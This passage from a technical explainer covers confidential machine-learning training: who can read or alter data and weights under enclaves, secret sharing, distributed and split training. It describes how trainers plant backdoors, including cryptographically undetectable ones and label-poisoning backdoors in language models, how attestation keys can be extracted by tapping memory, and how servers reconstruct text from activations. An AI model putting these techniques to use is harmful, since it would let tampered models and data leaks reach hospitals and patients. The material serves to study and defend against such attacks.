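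Ordinary encryption doesn't remove any entries from P's row. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) distinguishes data at rest on a disk, data in transit over a network and data in use by a program. Cloud providers routinely encrypt stored data and network traffic, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the records to train on them, and an administrator can then read them from memory. *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (Sharma and Chen, 2020) notes that customers can't verify that a provider isn't looking at their data.

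H has no account on P's machines and never receives M's files, so its direct access is "none". But every record and weight passes through H's chips. A deliberate flaw in their design could give H indirect access to everything in the table, and to the data of every other customer who uses the same chips.

### BadNets: passing the buyer's test

A customer who outsources training will normally test the model before accepting it, but *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that such a test may not reveal a backdoor. In its setup, a user sends a trainer the training data and the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), and the trainer returns the weights. The user accepts the model if it reaches a target accuracy on validation data that the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer therefore has to fit a backdoor into the user's chosen architecture while keeping the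 model accurate enough on ordinary inputs to pass.

Gu and colleagues began with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged dataset. They did this 90 times, once for each pairing of a true digit with a false label. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the altered images.

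They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They tried three stickers.

| Model | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
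| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at the average would probably accept all of these models, but checking each type of sign might lead them to question the bomb version, which lost 12 points on speed-limit signs. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

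A data supplier with enough influence over the records could have carried out the attacks described so far. The next experiment also involved editing weights by hand, which requires write access that P has as the trainer but a data supplier such as hospital A doesn't. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the US model and retrains its final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones. The researchers then found the units in the US network that responded to the sticker and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

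Researchers responded with methods for finding backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Neural Cleanse. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to inputs that makes the model assign them to that class. If one class needs a suspiciously small change, the model probably has a backdoor. This method works well when the trigger is a sticker but can miss triggers spread across the whole image. Attackers then designed triggers to avoid the known detectors, and defenders designed new detectors.

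### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether defenders can detect a backdoor planted by the trainer. In the paper's definition, the trainer keeps a secret key that lets them change the model's output for any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

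They proved one theorem about inspectors who can only query the model. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

1. P trains an honest model and creates a pair of keys.
2. P adds a routine that treats part of each scan as a message and another part, such as the last bits of certain pixels, as a signature. The routine contains only the public key.
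3. An ordinary scan has no valid signature, so the honest model gives the diagnosis.
4. Someone with the secret key changes those last bits into a valid signature, and the routine reverses the diagnosis.

The theorem applies to any model and assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. M could test the model for years without finding a scan on which it differs from the honest version. If M could read the weights, it still couldn't find such a scan, but it might notice the added routine, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the routine is hidden.

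The other main theorem covers inspectors who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains why this is a stronger guarantee: an inspector with the weights can run every test that a user with queries can, and can examine the model's internals as well. The theorem applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of

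*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ cos(2π(*g*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ))

Here *x* is the input, and *g*·*x* means multiplying the matching entries of *g* and *x* and adding the results. Training sets only the *w*'s. The *g*'s and *b*'s are random and stay fixed.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret list *k* and draws the *g*'s so that each *g*·*k* is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If *g*·*k* is 1.5, adding *k* changes the total to 1.6 and the cosine to −0.81. Because every term in the sum changes sign, the answer does too.

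To an inspector who doesn't know *k*, the *g*'s look like random numbers. Spotting the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. The theorem assumes that this is infeasible because it is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on these problems being hard. The guarantee would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve them.

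P could run exactly the algorithm that M asked for, on M's data, and tamper only with the random numbers. A mathematical proof that P had run the right code would therefore not rule out tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer. They add that such proofs take the trainer considerably more work than training itself, and don't help a customer who is paying for expertise and has no code of its own to specify. M should count the random numbers as part of the training code in the table, since whoever chooses them can partly determine the weights.

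The theorem applies to a network whose hidden layer is left random, whereas most networks train all their layers. The paper left open whether the backdoor could survive further training. Anyone who sees a scan before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the trainer's. So although the backdoor is hidden, it gives P little advantage over a determined attacker.

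### What later work has added

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that does give the trainer an advantage, and extended it to deep networks. The trainer plants a list of numbers *z* such that the model gives nearly the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, even though the inputs are far apart. P could use *z* to alter a scan visibly while barely changing the model's output. Without *z*, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. An inspector who had only the model could barely distinguish it from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power, because the two are statistically so close. The proof requires a first layer that compresses the input with fixed random weights, limits on how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences, and inputs made of whole numbers, as images are. Many networks don't meet the first two conditions.

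Choudhary and colleagues used more familiar models, including ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. They added a faint pattern to a few columns of weights in the final layers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is infeasible at the chosen settings.

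Their guarantee compares the backdoored model with a clean model that also has noise added to its weights, not with the original model. If the original is public, M could compare the two files and see that someone had changed the weights. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which M might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) reached a more encouraging result for defenders facing attackers who control only the labels of poisoned examples. To install a backdoor this way, training has to learn a rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's training to learn. This held in experiments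 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, where no version of the backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

This makes a hospital that poisons data easier to investigate than a dishonest trainer, because Kaneko's argument doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. The argument also applies only if the defender has already collected representative triggers, which M might be able to do only after an attack.

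M may be able to stop a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands without checking for germs. Suppose the correct risk score is twice a patient's age, and a backdoored model returns 0 for age 54. M could pick a random number, say 30, add it to 54, and ask for the scores at 84 and 30. The model returns 168 and 60, which differ by 108, the correct score for 54. P could corrupt the answer for age 54, but it couldn't predict which other ages M would ask about, and corrupting most of them would ruin the model's accuracy.

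The method needs only query access, and M can use it on a model from anyone, but the proofs require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The relation between a scan's pixels and a pneumonia diagnosis is unlikely to be that simple. M would be safer running its own code on rented machines, with its own random numbers, if it could stop P from interfering with the job.

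### Training inside an enclave

An enclave is a hardware-protected area meant to keep its contents from the machine's operator. With isolation, the processor blocks the hypervisor and other outside software from reading or changing the enclave's memory. Memory encryption scrambles data before it leaves the processor, so someone who reads the memory chips gets only encrypted data. Remote attestation lets a customer check what software the enclave contains before sending it anything secret.

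*Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes how data owners and a model owner can share a single enclave. M and the hospitals could follow much the same procedure on current hardware.

1. M prepares the training program and the operating system it will run on. The hospitals review the program and note its hash, a kind of checksum.
2. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own key and uploads them to P's storage. P never receives the keys.
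3. P starts the software in an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
4. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. The GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation, produce a signed report of their own.
5. M and the hospitals check that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the hash is the one they agreed on.
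6. The hospitals send their keys through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
7. The program decrypts the records, trains the model and sends the weights to M.

Attestation would also protect M from a trainer who swaps the code or edits the weights, because P could not change the program after step 5 without breaking the isolation. M would still need to get its random numbers from a source P can't influence, such as a generator inside the processor.

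*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls this computational integrity, meaning assurance that an output came from running a particular program. It doesn't show that the program is harmless or that its inputs are true. If M used code from the malicious supplier S, the enclave would run that code and the attestation report would still be valid. The enclave would also train on false labels if hospital A sent them.

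The hospitals therefore need to read the code, which M may want to keep secret. Zhang and colleagues solve this by splitting the program in two. One part handles records, and the data owners can inspect it. The other part updates the model and stays private, running in a separate enclave that receives only combined results. With an ordinary single-enclave design, M would have to either reveal its methods or ask the hospitals to trust code they can't inspect.

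Security also depends on how much software is inside the boundary. Duy and colleagues explain that users of Intel's older SGX design have to trust only the processor and the program in the enclave. Intel's newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to run ordinary training software but also puts an operating system inside the boundary. A flaw in the operating system could expose the records even if the hardware worked perfectly.

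### The cost on current GPUs

Early enclaves were impractical for large models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training a small image model inside an SGX enclave took 2.9 times as long as training it outside, even with small batches. The largest suitable machine they could rent had only 168 megabytes of protected memory, far less than modern GPUs have.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Training ran about 10 to 13% slower with protection, so a job that would normally take ten days would take a little over eleven.

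The GPUs calculated as fast as before. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the intermediate results that the eight GPUs constantly exchanged while training one model. M's model, with 100 million weights, would fit on a single GPU, so M could avoid those exchanges and would probably see a smaller slowdown.

The figures for running a finished model vary more. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with some standard configurations. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two language models on an older GPU. A customer should therefore measure the loss on its own workload before budgeting.

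Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Their training result comes from one machine. They didn't measure attestation time or training across several machines, where data would also have to cross a network. They also assumed that the enclave was secure.

### When the operator can touch the memory

Attacks published in 2025 make it hard to accept Asad and Grunseid's claim that confidential computing protects even against someone with physical access to the machine. In three projects, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, academic researchers placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM's board cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than about $1,000.

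WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how servers encrypt memory. To save time and space, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. Someone watching the connection to memory can't read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats. The researchers watched the processor sign something, compared the encrypted values with a list built beforehand, and worked out the secret key used to sign its attestation reports. WireTap did this for SGX on machines with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended it to newer machines with DDR5 memory, including those that use TDX.

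With that key, P could break the procedure at step 4 by running M's software on an unprotected machine, forging a report that the software was in a genuine enclave, and waiting for the hospitals to send their keys. TEE.fail showed that forged reports could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, because a customer relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU is attached to a protected machine. P would need to tap only one machine to obtain a key, and could use it until the manufacturer found out and revoked it.

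Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a product description, but it leaves out physical attacks by P, the party M is most worried about. P owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any server without raising suspicion.

Enclaves still remove a good deal of risk. Someone who breaks into P's network can't install a circuit board, and neither can another customer or a remote administrator. An enclave protects M from those people but not from P itself, or from a technician with a key to the server room. M should ask P who can enter that room, whether they work alone, and whether an outside auditor checks. A large provider with many customers would have more to lose from being caught tampering than an unknown company renting out a few cheap servers.

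Software attacks remain possible too. Duy and colleagues review many side-channel attacks, in which an operator learns about protected data from clues such as timing or the order in which a program uses memory. Zhang and colleagues do not guarantee that their design protects against these attacks or against attempts to restart an enclave from old data.

### Splitting the records between servers

Secure multiparty computation does not rely on protected hardware. Several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. One version uses additive secret sharing, which splits each number into random parts, called shares, that add up to the original. The servers calculate modulo a fixed number, subtracting it whenever a result reaches it, like hours on a clock.

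Suppose hospital A wants to hide a patient's age, 54, and works modulo 101. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 90, and sends it to P. It then calculates 54 − 90 = −36, adds 101 to get 65, and sends 65 to a second cloud provider, Q. Adding the two shares gives 90 + 65 = 155, and subtracting 101 recovers the age, 54.

P learns nothing about the age from its share. If Q's share were 81, the age would be 70, and if it were 31, the age would be 20. Every age from 0 to 100 matches exactly one possible share at Q, and these shares are all equally likely. No amount of computing power would help P, so the secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

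The servers can add hidden numbers without talking to each other. If another patient is 31, the hospital might split this into 12 for P and 19 for Q. P adds its shares and gets 90 + 12 = 102, which wraps around to 1. Q gets 65 + 19 = 84. Their results add up to 85, which is 54 + 31.

Multiplication is harder because each server would need the other's shares. The usual solution uses a "Beaver triple", which is two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The servers hold shares of all three numbers without knowing any of them. In the toy model with weight *w* = 3 and input *x* = 2, suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.

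1. The servers subtract their shares of *a* from their shares of *w*, exchange the results and learn that *w* − *a* = 1. This tells them nothing about *w*, because *a* is random and unknown to them.
2. They do the same for *x* and learn that *x* − *b* = 1.
3. Since *w* = *a* + 1 and *x* = *b* + 1, the product is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) = *ab* + *a* + *b* + 1. Each server adds its shares of *c*, *a* and *b*, and one of them also adds 1.
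4. The servers now hold shares of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, the model's prediction, and neither knows what it is.

Each multiplication uses up a fresh triple. The servers can produce triples themselves, but Sharma and Chen note that this requires resource-intensive cryptography. Real systems work modulo a much larger number and scale fractions up to whole numbers. At the end of training, P and Q send their shares of the weights to M, which adds them up.

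### Collusion and cost

The secrecy ends as soon as P and Q pool their shares. Sharma and Chen observe that collusion between the servers would expose both the training data and the model, and that many methods of this kind assume it won't happen. M would lose the protection if it rented both servers from P, or let one of its employees hold the passwords to both. An intruder who broke into both companies could also combine the shares, even if P and Q were honest. Two companies in different countries, with different owners and different software, would be a better choice, though the greater distance would slow every exchange.

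Most of the methods that Sharma and Chen reviewed also assume honest-but-curious servers. A malicious P could add 1 to its share of 90, which would change the patient's age to 55 without P knowing the old age or the new one. Other methods can detect this tampering, with more overhead. Some methods also save time by leaving the labels or the finished model unprotected, so M should check which columns of the table a method covers.

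The slowdown comes mainly from communication. With Beaver triples, the servers have to exchange a disguised copy of every weight at each training step, because each step changes the weights. M's 100 million weights, at eight bytes each, come to 800 megabytes, which take 0.64 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. Training on batches of 32 records for 100 passes through M's dataset would take about 94,000 steps, so this exchange alone would add up to about 17 hours. Operations such as ReLU, which must check whether a hidden number is negative, require many further exchanges. A third server can reduce the traffic, but then M has to trust more companies not to cooperate.

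Two papers from 2022 report complete training runs using secret sharing. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, Keller and Sun trained a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, a task that takes minutes on an ordinary computer. In *Piranha*, Watson, Wagh and Popa used GPUs to train a VGG-type image network in a little over a day. Newer hardware should be faster, but these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model. Secret sharing might suit M if it trained a small model on tables of measurements. For a large model, an enclave would be far more practical, with an overhead of 10 to 13%.

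### What remains in P's row

The table compares what P can do when M rents its machines. P has no access to the predictions in any of these cases.

| Protection | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Party that M must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | P |
| Enclave, if P attacks only through software | delete | read, delete | delete | delete | H, the GPU maker and whoever reviewed the code |
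| Enclave, if P taps the memory | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | P's technicians |
| Secret sharing with Q | change or delete without reading | read, write (its own copy) | change or delete without reading | change or delete without reading | P and Q not to collude |

"Delete" remains in every protected row because P can always switch off the machine or erase the encrypted files, so M needs copies elsewhere. Using an enclave makes H more important, because H certifies the processor's keys, and a mistake or a dishonest employee at H could make any machine look genuine. M has little reason to worry about H without an enclave, since P can read everything anyway. Secret sharing adds a row for Q, with the same entries as P's.

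Either method could also keep the records from M. The hospitals could send their keys only to the enclave, or their shares only to P and Q, and M would receive nothing but the finished weights, which can still leak training records. Luqman and colleagues warn that encrypting the training data doesn't prevent this leakage, and Zhang and colleagues state that their system doesn't prevent membership inference or data extraction by the model owner. M could also have written the training code to hide records in the weights.

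The hospitals could reduce this risk by insisting on code that uses differential privacy. If the code ran on M's own servers, they would have to trust M that the program added the noise. If it ran in an enclave, they could read the code beforehand and use the attestation report to check that P had loaded the same version, provided that nobody had tapped the memory.

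## Training spread across many machines

Company M's diagnostic model fits on a single GPU. Many larger models do not, and even M might use several machines, say eight, to finish training sooner. What each machine can read and change depends on whether M divides the data, the model or both.

### One owner or eight

Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that conventional distributed training often takes place within one organisation, while federated learning usually involves participants who only partly trust each other. If M owns all eight machines and the same administrators run them with the same credentials, the access table needs no new rows, because M's row already includes everything the machines handle.

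Spreading training across more machines gives an intruder more places to break in. Marchal and colleagues point out that data can leak through a single compromised machine, and that the machines doing the calculations may be less secure than the one coordinating them.

If eight companies each contributed a machine, each company would be a separate party with its own row. It would have access to whatever its machine handles.

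### Splitting the data

In data parallelism, every machine has a complete copy of the model and works on different records.

1. M's storage platform gives each machine 3,750 of the 30,000 records.
2. Each machine calculates a gradient from a few of its records. If M trains on batches of 32, each machine handles four records at a time.
3. The machines average their gradients.
4. Each machine uses the average to update its copy of the model, so all eight copies stay the same.

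Each machine can therefore read the whole model and read or alter its own records. Marchal and colleagues conclude that a break-in on one machine exposes only a subset of the data, which is true if each machine keeps the same records throughout. But training software commonly reshuffles the whole dataset before every pass. With eight machines, each would have handled about 74% of the records after ten passes and practically all of them after 100. M could limit the exposure by giving each machine the same records on every pass, though training may work less well without reshuffling.

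An attacker who controls one machine can also ignore its records and send a false gradient. If the attacker knows how the system combines the gradients, they can scale up the false one until it outweighs those from the seven honest machines.

### Parameter servers and all-reduce

The machines can average their gradients through a parameter server, a central machine that collects the gradients and sends back updated weights. The server can read each machine's contribution separately and can change the weights that everyone receives. In M's case, each gradient would cover only four records, and gradients from small batches are the easiest to invert. Marchal and colleagues describe a version in which each machine trains on its whole share before sending anything to the server, so the server receives the combined effect of many steps rather than the gradient from each one.

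They also list the parameter server as having access to the training data, although it needs only weights and gradients. If another company ran the server, M could withhold the training data but would still have to treat access to the gradients as partial read access to that data.

Ring all-reduce does the same job without a central machine. The machines form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into as many chunks as there are machines. Suppose the ring has four machines, and their contributions to one chunk are 2, 5, −1 and 4.

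1. Machine 1 sends 2 to machine 2.
2. Machine 2 adds 5 and sends 7 to machine 3.
3. Machine 3 adds −1 and sends 6 to machine 4.
4. Machine 4 adds 4 to get the total, 10, and the total then travels around the ring to the others.

Machine 2 receives machine 1's raw contribution, while machines 3 and 4 receive only partial sums. The other three chunks travel at the same time, each starting from a different machine, so every machine receives one raw chunk from the neighbour before it.

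Machines can learn a little more by subtraction. When machine 3 receives the total of 10, it can subtract the 6 it sent and learn that machine 4 contributed 4. Each machine can therefore learn one chunk from each of its two neighbours. With eight machines, a chunk is an eighth of a gradient, but that may be enough to recover a record if it includes the right part of the first layer. With two machines, each can subtract its own gradient from the total to get the other's entire gradient.

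Dang and colleagues describe all-reduce as a method for trusted clusters, but it still requires authenticating the machines and protecting the connections between them. It may also be hard to identify which machine sent a false gradient, because the machines mostly receive sums.

### Storing an eighth of the weights

Data parallelism stores eight copies of the model, which is wasteful if the model is large. Under full sharding, each machine permanently stores only an eighth of the weights. M's weights take 400 megabytes, so each machine would store 50 megabytes.

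A machine needs all of a layer's weights to run that layer, so it first collects the missing seven eighths from the other machines and deletes them afterwards. By the end of a training step, it has held all 400 megabytes of the model's weights, and a malicious machine could save each layer instead of deleting it. Its entry in the access table should therefore be "read" for the whole model.

Sharding a model across eight machines limits what a stolen disk exposes, because each disk holds only an eighth of the model. Sharding also gives each machine direct write access to its own eighth, because the other machines use whatever weights it sends them.

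### Splitting the model

In model parallelism, each machine trains a different part of the model. The most common way to do this across slow connections is a pipeline, which splits the model between layers. The machine with the first layers processes the records and sends its activations to the next machine, which processes those and sends on its own. The last machine produces the predictions and calculates the loss. Gradients then travel back through the pipeline so each machine can update its layers.

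Marchal and colleagues contradict themselves about who has access to the data when training is spread across many machines. They write in one passage that every machine has access to the whole training dataset, and in another that only the few machines training the input layer do, while most receive only intermediate values. The second account fits a pipeline, where a machine in the middle can work with only the activations and gradients it receives.

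All eight machines could still have access to the records in a particular system. M might connect them to the same storage for convenience, which would let them all read the records whether or not they needed them. M might also split every layer across the machines instead of giving each machine whole layers. Each machine would then help calculate the first layer and would usually need the input to do so. An analyst should check both the storage permissions and how M has divided the model.

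Neither passage discusses the labels. The last machine needs them to calculate the loss, so in M's pipeline it would receive data showing which patients had pneumonia. In language modelling, the label for each token is the next token of the same text. To score the model's prediction after "the patient has", the last machine needs the next word, "pneumonia". It therefore receives essentially the whole text, just as the first machine does.

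The table shows what one of M's eight machines can access, assuming M gives it only the data it needs. "Partial" means indirect access.

| Machine | Training records | Intermediate values | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | read, write (3,750 per pass) | read, write (own gradient), read (average) | read (all), partial write |
| Data parallelism with full sharding | read, write (3,750 per pass) | read, write (own gradient), read (average for its eighth) | read (all), write (its eighth), partial write (the rest) |
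| Pipeline, first machine | read, write (all scans) | read, write (those it handles) | read, write (its layers), partial write (the rest) |
| Pipeline, middle machine | partial read | read, write (those it handles) | read, write (its layers), partial write (the rest) |
| Pipeline, last machine | read, write (all labels), partial read (scans) | read, write (those it handles) | read, write (its layers), partial write (the rest) |

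A pipeline keeps most of the weights from any one machine, but it makes training depend more on each machine. Marchal and colleagues rate a malicious machine as a bigger threat in model parallelism than in data parallelism, because a change to one layer affects the whole model. The last machine is especially powerful because all the earlier layers learn from the gradients it sends back, so it could train them for a different purpose. A breakdown also does more harm in a pipeline, which stops unless another machine can take over the missing layers, while data parallelism can continue without one of its machines.

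### Split learning

Split learning keeps records with their owner by dividing the model into a short pipeline. A client runs the first few layers on its own records, and a server with more computing power runs most of the model.

To see what passes between hospital A and M, suppose they split a toy model with two weights. Hospital A holds the weight 3 and M holds the weight 2. A patient's record has the input 2 and the correct answer 10.

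1. A multiplies its weight by the input and sends the activation, 3 × 2 = 6, to M, along with the correct answer.
2. M predicts 2 × 6 = 12, so the squared error is (12 − 10)² = 4.
3. M calculates the gradient for its own weight, 2 × (12 − 10) × 6 = 24, and updates it.
4. M calculates the gradient for the activation, 2 × (12 − 10) × 2 = 8, and sends it to A.
5. A multiplies this by its input to get the gradient for its own weight, 8 × 2 = 16, and updates it.

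M never receives the input, but if it has A's weight, 3, it can divide the activation by 3 to recover the input, 2. Real layers are harder to reverse, but a server often has the client's layers because they came from a public model or from the server itself.

The two-part split in this example also gives M the labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a U-shaped split that avoids this. The client keeps the last layers as well as the first, so the server returns its activations and the client calculates the loss without sharing the labels. The U-shaped split doubles the traffic, but Liu and colleagues consider it essential for fine-tuning language models, because sending the labels would mean sending the text.

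Medical projects sometimes let the server see the labels. In *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (Akter, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the clients keep the early layers while a server makes the predictions and calculates the loss, so for one dataset the server would need to know which patients died in hospital. Akter and colleagues test for leakage by using a simple classifier to attempt membership inference on the activations. They also clip the activations and add noise, but present this as a practical precaution without a formal privacy guarantee.

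### Decoys exposed by gradients

A U-shaped split protects the labels, but it requires the client to send gradients to the server, which creates another flow of data. In September 2026, Politis and Pappas showed in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* that a privacy test could miss a leak in this flow. They studied a system in which a trusted local machine held the text and an untrusted cloud machine ran the middle layers of a language model with 600 million weights.

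1. The local machine sent the cloud 80 rows of numbers at a time. Of these, 32 represented tokens from the real text and 48 were decoys. The local machine compressed and scrambled every row, then added noise.
2. The cloud ran its layers on all 80 rows and returned the results.
3. The local machine calculated the loss from the 32 real rows only, and sent the gradients for all 80 rows back to the cloud.

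The decoys had no effect on the loss, so their gradients were exactly zero. The cloud could pick out the real rows by their nonzero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 batches checked in each of nine training runs.

The system had passed its original privacy test, but that test examined only the rows that the local machine sent in step 1, so it did not cover one of the arrows in the data flow diagram.

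Finding the real rows revealed little of their contents. An attack on the contents was only about one percentage point more accurate (0.65 to 1.50 across the nine runs) than always guessing the most common token, which was right about 5 to 6% of the time. Most of this information came from the rows in step 1, and the gradients were mainly useful for identifying which rows to examine.

The main version of the system also reduced the model's quality too much to be useful, so Politis and Pappas repeated the test on a version that gave the cloud four layers instead of eleven. In six runs, this version met the quality limit and the original privacy limit, which capped the attacker's estimated gain at one percentage point. When the attacker could also use the gradients, the estimated gain rose to between 1.44 and 2.18 points, exceeding the privacy limit in all six runs.

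The local machine could fix the problem by clipping each row's gradient and adding noise. In three runs with this protection, the zeros disappeared, the attacks did no better than guessing, and the model's loss rose by only about 0.01.

The experiment covers one system and one small model. The six runs lasted only 2,000 training steps each, and both datasets came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Politis and Pappas did not measure five kinds of attack, including ones that combine information from many training steps. The leak is still easy to explain without statistics, because any system that leaves its decoys out of the loss and returns raw gradients will have the same zeros in those gradients.

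*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a later reanalysis by the same researchers, reports other mistakes in their programme. One test compared each activation with the next token instead of the current one, so it measured how well an attacker could predict the text and gave no evidence about how well one could recover it. Elsewhere in the programme, the researchers tried 19 versions of a split system, and none met all their requirements for privacy, quality and benefit from the server.

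A small model trained on the client alone did better than split training in all six comparisons. A hospital should run this comparison before sending anything to a server, because training locally may let it avoid the risk altogether.

### Reconstructing text from activations

Without such protections, a server can recover most of a client's text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tested this on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, split after its sixth layer. The attacker had the public version of the client's layers and some public text, but did not know the labels or interfere with training.

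For each position in the text, the attacker shortlisted 32 tokens that might have produced the activation. It ran them through its copy of the client's layers and kept the ones whose activations matched best. A second attacker also used the gradients from training to choose half of its candidates. The table shows the share of tokens each attacker recovered, and the share of 32-token passages it recovered without mistakes.

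| What the attacker saw | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |

The gradients raised token accuracy by about three percentage points but almost tripled the share of passages recovered exactly. A passage counts as exact only if all 32 tokens are right, so a small gain in token accuracy produces a much larger gain in exact recovery. If mistakes were independent, exact recovery would be about 15% without the gradients and 43% with them, which is close to the actual results. Even at the lower token accuracy, the recovered text would usually reveal the meaning of a hospital note.

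Adding small amounts of noise to the gradients or rounding them to eight bits barely helped, and token recovery stayed above 97% in both cases. One of the stronger defences tested blended each activation with a secret decoy from an earlier batch. This reduced exact recovery to 1.48% of passages or less, but the attacker still recovered 83 to 91% of tokens and about half to two thirds of the names. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. A hospital that looked only at exact recovery of passages might think this defence worked, although patients' names are among the things it most needs to protect.

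Other research on running finished models found similar weaknesses in adding noise as a defence. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) reports that noise reduced its attack's reconstruction score from 99.65 to 90.65, and that setting some activations to zero reduced it from 99.52 to 96.61.

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why noise works poorly as a defence when the server has a copy of the client's last layers. The server can use those layers to predict the next token just as the client does. Enough noise to spoil the server's predictions also spoils the client's, so the client can't train. With less noise, training improves the predictions of both the client and the server.

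Their alternative adds two small networks that stay with the client. One disguises the activations before they are sent to the server, and the other corrects the results that come back. The client trains the two together on public text, so that only the second network can undo the effects of the first. Jin and colleagues report strong protection with a modest loss of quality. Their threat model covers only an honest-but-curious server.

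A client could also split its activations into two secret shares and send one to each of two servers, as in *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026). One server still sees the labels, which in ordinary language model training would reveal the text. The lightweight version is exact only if the servers' layers are linear, meaning they only multiply by weights and add up the results and constants. Most neural network layers do more than that and would need slower cryptographic methods.

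A malicious server can also use an attack called training hijacking. The client updates its layers using gradients from the server, so the server can send gradients that train those layers to produce activations that are easier to turn back into the inputs. Batbaatar and Yoon cite earlier work in which malicious servers reconstructed inputs even when the client kept many layers. Adding noise to the gradients that the client sends would not stop this attack, because the harmful gradients come from the server.

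### Training among strangers

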